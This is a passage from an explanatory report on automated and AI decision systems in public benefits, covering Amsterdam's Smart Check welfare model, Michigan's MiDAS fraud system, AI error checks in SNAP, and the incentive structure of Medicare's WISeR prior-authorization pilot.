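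Officials reached many other families through investigations of suspected organized fraud. A team formed in 2013 from several parts of the tax authority pursued "facilitators," often childcare agencies that it suspected of arranging false claims. The team usually started from a tip, such as one from the police or a municipal health service, and then collected data on all the parents connected with the agency, including their nationalities. In one case, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The team sometimes looked up the parents' risk scores from the model, but the tax authority said the team did not use them to choose its targets. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged the use of nationality in these investigations discriminatory too.

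Computers retrieved the lists, but officials decided to search by nationality. That practice, the all-or-nothing approach and the €3,000 threshold would have remained without the model. The model added a steady supply of cases in which non-citizens were more likely to be scrutinized, and neither the reviewer nor the parent could question its selection.

### Do officials defer to an algorithm?

The officials who reviewed flagged claims could overrule the model, but it is unclear how often they did. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments on how Dutch participants respond to similar advice. Participants were asked to imagine sitting on a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future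 performance. Half were told that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, half that human consultants had, and all were told that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

The second and third experiments also varied the name of the lowest-scoring teacher. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname and others saw El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The table gives the share of participants who followed the score and dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher. The comparison of names includes only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second experiment and 1,203 in the third.

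| Experiment | Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from experts | Dutch name | Moroccan-Dutch name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Citizens were no more likely to follow an algorithm than an expert, and few followed either. In the first experiment, about as many people in the algorithm group dismissed the teacher with neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation as dismissed the one with the lowest score, so the algorithm's low score may have had almost no influence. By contrast, the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment often gave up a correct reading when the supposed AI disagreed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that people in aviation and medicine are used to reliable automation, whereas their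 participants had little experience of algorithms in government. The task was also easy to check because the contrary evidence was in plain words next to the score, while a Dutch benefits official saw a flag with no explanation.

The citizens in the second experiment were more likely to follow a low score when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, a pattern that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. The evidence is moderate. The difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which they had planned in advance, and was no longer significant when they excluded people who had misread the task. The pattern was also no stronger among participants who thought the score came from an algorithm. In that group, the share who followed the low score rose from 10.6% for a Dutch name to 11.6% for a Moroccan-Dutch one, while among those who thought experts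 had produced the score, it rose from 6.2% to 12.9%. The difference between these increases could be due to chance.

The civil servants, by contrast, followed the algorithm less often than they followed the experts, and were less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher than the Dutch one. They answered the survey within weeks of the government's resignation, and a third of them named the childcare scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination and to faulty algorithms. As evidence, they cite the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms. Of these, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the experts, a difference that could be due to chance.

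That explanation fits the timing, but nobody had given civil servants the same task before the scandal, so the difference between them and the citizens may have other causes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider whether professional training explains it, or whether participants wanted to appear unprejudiced in a survey from a panel linked to the government, but find both less convincing. If they are right, public blame can make officials more careful, though the experiment cannot show how long the effect lasts.

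### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. When someone applied for welfare, a caseworker read the application and could send it to the city's investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to take over the caseworkers' selection, so that investigators would look into fewer people but find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and that up to 125 fewer people would face debt collection. The Dutch newspaper Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping applicants out of debt by preventing overpayments, rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

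Trouw investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the journalism organization Lighthouse Reports, and the city gave them the model and its documentation. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), their joint account republished by the Pulitzer Center, puts the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city called this an estimate because existing staff had done much of the work. The projected savings would have covered that cost in under three months if they had been real.

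The model used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can indirectly reveal ethnic background. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of algorithm that lets staff see how each piece of information affected the score. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, after a flag one employee would check whether the case deserved an investigation, a second would investigate, and a third, from another department, would decide on the benefit. Staff also received training and instructions on not trusting the model too much.

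### Which kind of fairness?

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the method and results. The following figures for the first version show why the choice of fairness measure mattered.

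| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

By most of these measures the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that, by the city's labels, about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. When these rates differ, changing the model to reduce one gap can widen another. The labels were also open to doubt, because they depended partly on individual investigators' judgment.

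Amsterdam chose the second measure in the table because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. The city therefore included a burden on outsiders in its test of success. A city that considered only its budget would have cared mainly about how many flags led to savings.

The first version failed the test. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organizations rarely do before they introduce such a system, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

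To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. In tests, the gap by nationality almost disappeared, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction made full-time parents even more likely than other applicants to be flagged without cause, a gap the city had not examined.

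### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city used Smart Check on almost 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. It had decided beforehand that the model must treat groups fairly and select applications better than caseworkers did.

It met neither. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and investigations were barely more likely to find a problem. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than others. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

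The model plausibly flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data would probably overestimate the risk of ordinary applications, and the city flagged every application that scored above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have solved this problem, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

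The accounts differ on how closely the city could compare the model with people during the pilot. The article republished by the Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods, the model fully replaced the first human selection, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same cases. If so, the city had to compare the model with caseworkers' earlier performance, and differences between the applicants in the two periods may have affected the results.

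### Why the city could stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, and others on the team had wanted about another year to improve the model. Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticized him for it. Political pressure had also been growing, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

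His explanation is partly about blame. Fear of blame had helped keep Robodebt running, but Amsterdam had tried its model on relatively few people and had not built up years of debts to refund. After the childcare scandal, a politician could also expect far more criticism for continuing with a biased algorithm than for ending an experiment.

The measurements made the decision possible. Without figures for caseworkers, the team could have presented any error rate as an improvement on human judgment. It had also set its criteria before the pilot, so it could not easily switch afterward to a more flattering measure, such as the good results from the earlier tests. De Koning said the city wanted to see whether the model would work, instead of assuming it must.

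Outside critics had less influence. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in the fall of 2021. Its objections led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It had no veto, and the city went ahead. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting one bias could leave others, such as bias against migrant women. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month set for its start and had no vote on it. Still, the critics had objected on record before the results came in, which probably made a failed pilot harder to defend.

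The selection of applicants was still unfair after the pilot stopped, because the city went back to caseworkers whose bias against women and Dutch citizens it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, and Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, objected that people were holding the algorithm to a stricter standard than the caseworkers. Ending the model's use was reasonable, since, judging by the pilot's results, keeping it unchanged would have meant more investigations with little gain in accuracy. No one knows whether another year of testing would have produced something better than the caseworkers. If it would have, the city is now delegating too little to AI.

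Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Amsterdam had promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed the report several times. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

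## Michigan's unemployment fraud system and AI checks on US food aid

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system that could accuse people of fraud, fine them and collect the money without any employee reading the file. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. Michigan is now one of several US states using AI to look for mistakes in food aid. From October 2027, states that make too many payment errors will have to pay part of the cost of that aid, but wrongly denying a family aid does not count as a payment error.

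### How MiDAS found fraud

Five claimants sued the people and companies behind MiDAS in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. A December 2020 opinion in the case, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, explains how the system worked. MiDAS compared employers' records with what claimants had reported. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, due within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. If the claimant did not answer, the rules required a finding that the claimant had intentionally deceived the agency. Some answers also led to a fraud finding, even when the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS had no means of assessing intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

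Many people never saw the questionnaire. According to the complaint, as summarized in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2018 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS reviewed six years of claims and posted questions to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. The complaint also says that MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter. Robodebt similarly spread earnings over the fortnights of a year.

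Employees could also make fraud findings, but they applied the same rules. It was sometimes hard to tell afterward whether a person had been involved. In the case of Kristen Mendyk, one of the five claimants, an agency witness said an examiner had made the decisions. But the computer log showed the word "batch," which marked automatic steps, and the file had passed through its final stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

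### Penalties and the pressure to find fraud

When the agency found fraud, it demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of twice that amount, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more. Someone overpaid by $1,000 therefore owed $5,000 if the agency called it fraud, instead of $1,000 if it was a mistake. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered her questionnaire, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. When people did not pay, MiDAS intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency then took money from their wages.

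The plaintiffs alleged that the agency's contingency fund grew by about $152 million between late 2012 and October 2016. Some of the penalties must have been justified, so this figure does not measure what the agency gained from errors. Still, the agency had little financial reason to check whether a claimant's mistake was innocent, because the answer could only reduce what it was owed.

The agency was also under pressure to find more fraud. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, writes that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after a recession in which the state cut spending by $3 billion. The state's auditor general had found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years.

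CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company the state hired, advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh for claimants. It suggested offering fewer questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud. But CSG also recommended telling people plainly what the agency suspected, which the agency did not do, and having an examiner review each decision that MiDAS recommended. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so even with this safeguard, accepting the system's recommendation would have been easier than overriding it.

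The state's request for bids, which it drafted with CSG's help, went further and called for software that could decide every type of case "without staff intervention," according to a 2021 ruling also titled *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The system that MiDAS replaced had given claimants the specific facts against them and left the judgment to staff. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that nobody acted on his advice. The agency therefore had feasible alternatives in its earlier practice and its consultant's advice.

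### How often the findings were wrong

The most quoted figure about MiDAS is its 93% error rate. Associated Press (2017) traces it to a review made public in December 2016 and specifies that it covers cases the computer decided. According to the complaint in the *Cahoo* case, the review covered 22,427 cases, which implies about 20,900 wrong findings of fraud. Some of the people wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have received too much money. Mendyk conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake.

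The agency also reviewed about 28,000 other fraud findings from the same years. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If that rate held for the whole group, the two reviews together would have identified about 34,000 wrong findings. Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. The 93% rate does not apply to all of the agency's fraud findings, since more than half of those reviewed in the second group were upheld.

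Checking the files first would have been cheap by comparison. If an examiner's review cost $200, enough for a few hours of reading and phone calls, reviewing all 22,427 cases would have cost about $4.5 million. The state eventually had to review them anyway, after many of the accused had lost tax refunds and wages. Carr reports that some went bankrupt or lost their homes.

Part of the burden fell on the appeals system, where the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). Sharon Moffet-Massey, then the agency's director, had the automatic fraud decisions switched off around August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. When the US Department of Labor wrote the next month that an automated system may not decide fraud cases, she replied that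 the agency had found no such limit in the regulations. Michigan later outlawed fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

Michigan Capitol Confidential describes a later state audit that faulted the agency for setting penalties too low in 49.4% of cases, possibly missing $840 million. Criticism for lost revenue gives an agency some reason to prefer harsh rules, even after a scandal about false accusations.

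### Nine years to a settlement

Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. It then read the information he had sent, concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits, and returned the money. He sued in September 2015 on behalf of others in the same position.

The state spent much of the next seven years arguing that he had sued too late and could not claim damages. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people can sue the state for damages when it violates the state constitution, unless another adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenting justices thought only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an earlier, narrower test and denied damages under it. In January 2024, a court approved a $20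 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 before any legal fees. The state had already repaid benefits it had wrongly taken, and the settlement compensated people for the further harm.

The companies and officials in the federal case blamed one another or the software. FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, argued that it had only followed the agency's instructions and that MiDAS was not a "person" who could violate anyone's rights. In 2019 an appeals court rejected the second argument as an attempt to deflect blame onto a computer system that FAST had itself implemented. In 2023 the same court ruled in favor of Moffet-Massey and Geskey, officials who had run the system. Chief Judge Sutton (2023) wrote in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* that the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law, the standard for holding officials personally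 liable, so the two officials did not have to pay them damages.

### How the government measures errors in food aid

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, known as SNAP or food stamps, helps about 36 million Americans buy groceries. States decide who qualifies, and until now the federal government has paid the full cost of the benefits. Each year, reviewers check a random sample of cases to estimate each state's payment error rate. The U.S. Code defines this rate as the overpayment rate plus the underpayment rate, each as a share of the benefits paid. A state that pays one family $100 too much and another $100 too little has therefore made $200 in errors, even though its total spending is unchanged.

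The national error rate for fiscal 2025, which ended that September, was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, according to USDA (2026), the federal department that oversees the program. Underpayments accounted for 1.33 percentage points, according to CBPP (2026), a think tank that opposes the new penalties, leaving 9.29 points of overpayments. Most of these errors are not fraud. A family may forget to report a change in its rent, or a caseworker may enter the wrong wage. USDA (2025) said that the rate does not measure fraud.

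The rate also leaves out small errors, which in fiscal 2026 meant those of up to $58. The Foundation for Government Accountability (2025), which wants stricter controls, argues that this makes official rates far too low. It cites an analysis of 2013 data in which errors below the limit made up 38% of misspent dollars.

### What crossing a threshold costs

Section 10105 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, makes a state's share of food aid costs depend on its error rate.

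| State's payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays | Annual cost if benefits total $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% | $50 million |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% | $100 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $150 million |

Suppose a state that pays $1 billion in benefits has an error rate of 10.1% instead of 9.9%. The difference is $2 million in errors, but it costs the state $50 million. A $1 million AI tool would pay for itself, on average, if it had a 2% chance of keeping the state below the 10% threshold. This helps explain why a state might buy one before anyone has shown that it works.

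Caseworkers might also be worth the money, although the same law makes them more expensive for states. CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* explains that the federal share of administrative costs fell from 50% to 25% on October 1, 2026. If a caseworker costs $100,000 a year, including overheads, the state's share rose from $50,000 to $75,000. At that rate, the $50 million would cover about 667 caseworkers for a year, while the price of the tool would cover 13.

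The penalty begins on October 1, 2027, the start of fiscal 2028. For that year, it is based on a state's error rate from either fiscal 2025 or 2026, whichever the state chooses, and from fiscal 2029 it is based on the rate from three years earlier, according to Ballotpedia's *Implementation of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program provisions*. Fiscal 2026 is over, so a tool that a state introduces now cannot affect its penalty until fiscal 2030.

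The rate also depends partly on luck, because it comes from a sample. A state whose true rate is 9.9% could easily draw a sample that puts it at 10.1%. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, find that chance alone will make the amount states owe vary considerably from year to year.

The law also has an exception that rewards very high error rates. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) reports that states whose fiscal 2025 rate was at least 13.34% will pay nothing until fiscal 2029 at the earliest. Six states and the District of Columbia qualify, including Alaska, whose rate was over 23%. In the example, a state that used a 13.2% rate from 2025 would owe $150 million for fiscal 2028, while one with a 13.4% rate would owe nothing that year.

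### What states have bought

Michigan's SNAP payment error rate rose from 9.53% in fiscal 2024 to 9.89% in fiscal 2025, just below the 10% threshold. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* puts the state's possible bill at $300 million, which implies about $3 billion in annual benefits. Crossing 10% would therefore cost Michigan about $150 million more, four times the $37.5 million it is spending to reduce errors.

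Part of the state's response is the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), which combines AI with fixed rules to find possible mistakes in a case before a caseworker approves it. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, drawing on an investigation by the news outlet Proof News, reports that MiCARA reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or under $9 per case. At that pace it would find $600,000 a year, or 0.02% of Michigan's benefits. If the $150,000 is a monthly amount and the mistakes would have continued for a year, the total could approach 0.25% of benefits. Both estimates assume that all the potential errors were real, and Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case.

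Nevada spent about $1 million on software from SAS that gives each case a risk score so that staff can start with the cases most likely to contain mistakes. SAS reported that the software helped staff find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months. Over a year, overpayments at that rate would total about $1.6 million. Nevada says the tool has not caused any wrongful refusals or delays. These results come from the seller and the buyer, and Nevada had a relatively low error rate to begin with. West Virginia paid nearly $900,000 for the same product and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027.

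Florida's legislature set aside $4 million for machine learning to reduce SNAP errors. WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026) links the plan to the new penalties. Seven members of Congress made the same link in a letter that Blake quotes, and called the technology "relatively unproven."

The penalties have helped sales. John Maynard of SAS said that what had been a "nice-to-have" had quickly become a "must-have." In Michigan, SAS had contracted in December 2012 to supply fraud-detection software whose results would feed into MiDAS. The *Cahoo* plaintiffs originally sued SAS too, but it was no longer a defendant when the court ruled in December 2020.

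Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that a flag goes to a caseworker, who makes the decision. The caseworker may find the mistake in the file or ask the family for more evidence. MiDAS, by contrast, could flag a case and impose a penalty on its own. How much the caseworker's review protects families depends on whether caseworkers have time to investigate flags and can safely disregard them.

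Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that David Knezek, the chief operating officer of Michigan's health department, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud." He was discussing the payment error rate, but most payment errors are not fraud. A caseworker who hears flagged cases described as likely fraud may treat a family's missing payslip too suspiciously.

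### Refused families do not count

The error rate is based on a sample of only households that receive SNAP, so wrongly refusing an eligible family does not raise it. The government measures such refusals separately, but they do not count toward the new penalty. The rule therefore gives states a reason to refuse anyone whose case looks doubtful. It gives them no reason to pay recipients less than the correct amount, because underpayments count as errors.

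Suppose the state with $1 billion in benefits and a 10.1% error rate identifies a group of doubtful cases that would receive $10 million, $3 million of it in error and $7 million correctly. If the state refuses them all, its errors fall from $101 million to $98 million and its total benefits from $1 billion to $990 million, which brings its error rate down to 9.9%. The state's bill falls from $150 million to $99 million, while eligible families lose $7 million in food aid.

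The new law makes the state bear more of the loss from an overpayment, but the state still bears almost none of the loss from a wrongful refusal. This gives the state a reason to refuse doubtful cases, and a tool that flags them makes it easier to do so. A caseworker risks adding to the error rate by approving a flagged case, but not by refusing it.

No published figures show that states are using AI to refuse eligible people. SNAP enrollment has fallen since the law passed, but the law also tightened eligibility, so the decline is weak evidence of this. The ACLU of Michigan objects to using AI for benefit decisions where there are "incentives to deny the benefits in error," according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

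### The states' case for earlier checks

Payment errors also hurt recipients. A family that receives too much may have to pay it back, even when the state made the mistake. If a caseworker overlooks a payslip and overpays a family by $80 a month for ten months, the family can owe $800 that it has already spent on food. Catching the error before the first payment prevents this debt, and catching an underpayment gets the family the right amount from the start. Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, argues that the debate has concentrated on state budgets and overlooked low-income households, which improper payments affect most.

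In News From The States' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), Knezek says his department can manually review only a relatively small number of cases. He hopes the tool will eventually scan every case before payment. Michigan also uses software to read documents such as payslips and enter the figures, which a person can verify. That could prevent typing errors without casting suspicion on anyone. If the tools mainly correct amounts and staff resolve flags quickly, refusing to use the tools would leave families with mistakes that a state could have fixed cheaply.

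A state could find out which is happening by having experienced staff re-examine a random sample of the flagged applications it refused. If each review cost, say, $100, then 1,000 reviews would cost $100,000, a tenth of what Nevada paid for its tool. But under the current rule, the state would gain nothing financially by correcting any wrongful refusals it found, and its error rate could rise.

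## Medicare's WISeR pilot: contractors paid when requests are refused

Since January 2026, six technology companies have decided whether Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, will pay for certain treatments in six states. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, calls this program the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. A company earns a share of Medicare's savings from each refusal that stands, and nothing for approving a request. The SNAP penalty, by comparison, gives states only an indirect reason to refuse doubtful cases.

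### Asking before treatment

Prior authorization means that a doctor asks an insurer to agree to pay for a treatment before providing it. Private insurers use it widely, including those that offer Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government-run Original Medicare. In Original Medicare, doctors have mostly treated patients first and then billed one of the regional contractors that process claims. These contractors review only a small percentage of claims before paying, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

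CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) set out the rules of the pilot, which runs from January 1, 2026, to December 31, 2031. The pilot covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of neck vertebrae, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS tried to exclude emergency care and other care that would be dangerous to delay.

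The six companies are Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona (TechTarget, *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*). About 6.4 million people in those states have Original Medicare (Terzo, 2026, *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*).

A company's software can approve a request on its own, but a clinician with relevant expertise, supplied by the company, must review every refusal. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician. A formal appeal is harder because the doctor must first provide the treatment, bill for it and have the claim refused. The appeal figures therefore leave out patients who go without the treatment.

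A doctor can also skip prior authorization, treat the patient and send in the bill. The company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, and the doctor may wait weeks or months to learn whether she will be paid.

### How a refusal becomes a fee

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains how the agency calculates the company's fee for refusing a request. In symbols:

fee = benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality adjustment

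The benchmark is the average amount Medicare spends in that region when a patient has the treatment, including extras that doctors usually bill with it. The discount accounts for claims Medicare would have refused anyway. If the ordinary contractors used to refuse 3% of claims for a treatment as medically unnecessary, CMS takes 3% off. The payment rate is the company's share of what is left, up to 20% according to Terzo. The quality adjustment lowers the fee if the company's decisions are too slow or inaccurate.

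For a treatment with a $5,000 benchmark, a 3% discount, a 20% payment rate and no reduction for quality, the contractor's fee is $5,000 × 0.97 × 0.20 = $970. Medicare keeps the other $4,030. If the doctor skipped prior authorization, CMS uses the amount it would have paid on the actual claim instead of the benchmark.

A company can collect only one fee per patient for a given treatment, however many times the doctor requests it. It loses the fee if it later approves the request or if the doctor or patient wins an appeal. The 2025 rules gave doctors an initial 120 days to resubmit a request and let CMS hold back the fee for up to a year if they did.

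The formula does not deduct the cost of whatever care the patient gets instead. If the company refuses a request for a steroid injection and the patient ends up having back surgery, which costs Medicare far more, the company still earns its fee for the refusal. CMS said it might track increases in surgery and pain prescriptions after refusals, but to measure quality, not to correct the savings figure.

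### When a wrong refusal still pays

The company pays for its own reviews, so if every request it received were valid and it approved them all, it would lose money. It also earns the same fee for a wrong refusal as for a correct one unless someone gets the decision reversed. Let F be the fee, q the share of wrong refusals that doctors or patients contest, and v the share of contested ones that they win. Suppose the required clinician review costs h and a contest costs the company another k in staff time. Compared with approving the request, a wrong refusal earns the company on average

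F·(1 − q·v) − h − q·k.

The nearest figures for q and v come from Medicare Advantage. Terzo's outlet, 24/7 Wall St., reported that these plans refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, that nine in ten refusals were not appealed, and that about four in five appeals succeeded. The table keeps v at 80% and varies q. It uses illustrative values of $60 for h and $100 for k, and allows at most one contest per case. The fee is $970 for the $5,000 treatment and $97 for a $500 one.

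| Share of wrong refusals contested | Company's gain per wrong refusal, $5,000 treatment | Company's gain per wrong refusal, $500 treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $822 | $19 |
| 50% | $472 | −$52 |
| 90% | $122 | −$123 |

The contractor profits from wrongly refusing the expensive treatment even if doctors contest 90% of those refusals. Wrongly refusing the cheap one stops being profitable once doctors contest about 21%, because the fee barely covers the clinician's time. The danger is therefore greatest for costly treatments, such as implanted devices and surgery. Doctors may contest those refusals more often because they also have more money at stake, and resubmitting a WISeR request takes less effort than a formal appeal, so a contest rate of 10% could well be too low.

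CMS argues that the single fee encourages companies to decide correctly the first time, because they must pay for every further review themselves. In the example, that is true of the $500 treatment, but for the $5,000 treatment another review costs little compared with the fee.

A poor quality score cuts a company's payments by only 5% to 10%, according to a CMS data guide reviewed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for records about the program. The cut also applies to fees for correct refusals, which could make it a stronger deterrent. A company that correctly refuses 1,000 requests for the $5,000 treatment earns $970,000, so a 10% cut would cost it $97,000. But if doctors contest a tenth of its wrong refusals, each wrong refusal still brings in an average of about $733 after the cut and review costs. With more than 132 wrong refusals, the company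 would earn more than if it had made none.

CMS can also demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment altogether or remove a company from the program. The threat of removal may matter more than the fee reductions to a company that hopes to stay until 2031. In the $5,000 example with 10% of refusals contested, the company would have to pay a penalty of about $10,300 for each reversed refusal, on top of losing the fee, for money alone to remove the incentive to refuse.

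None of this shows that any company has refused valid requests to earn more. Innovaccer at first approved every request automatically. About a month before the launch, it told CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested, and that it would approve requests this way until the software was ready. According to EFF, Innovaccer wrote that this was the only option because CMS would not delay the start. Innovaccer earned no fees from those approvals, and Medicare paid for any unnecessary treatments that were approved.

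### Paying for reviews instead of refusals

Medicare pays its ordinary contractors for what their reviews cost, so they have no financial reason to prefer either refusing or paying a claim, though they may still be careless.

Medicare had previously used contingency payments for contractors called Recovery Auditors, who keep a share of the overpayments they recover. As GAO notes, they review only claims that Medicare has already paid. A mistake under WISeR can prevent a patient from getting treatment, while a Recovery Auditor's mistake can cost a hospital money after the patient has been treated.

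GAO reviewed the pilot because four Democratic senators asked whether CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it began, as the Congressional Review Act requires for new rules. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, replied that its notice announcing WISeR was only guidance. It also argued that the companies had joined voluntarily and that the pilot did not change what Medicare covers.

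On May 12, 2026, GAO rejected that position, concluding that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over the selected claims from the ordinary contractors to the technology companies. The ordinary contractors still issue the approval or refusal, but they must follow the technology company's decision, so they have what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority without real authority. GAO added that although the companies had volunteered, doctors in the six states had little choice about taking part.

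GAO reasoned partly that the new technology and the companies' share of the savings could both affect which claims succeed, even with the coverage rules unchanged. It cited the American Medical Association, which had warned CMS in July 2025 that paying reviewers based on the volume of refusals created a clear risk to necessary care. But GAO was deciding a legal question about possible effects, and it described the actual effect on coverage decisions as unclear. It also acknowledged that clinicians must make the final decision on refusals.

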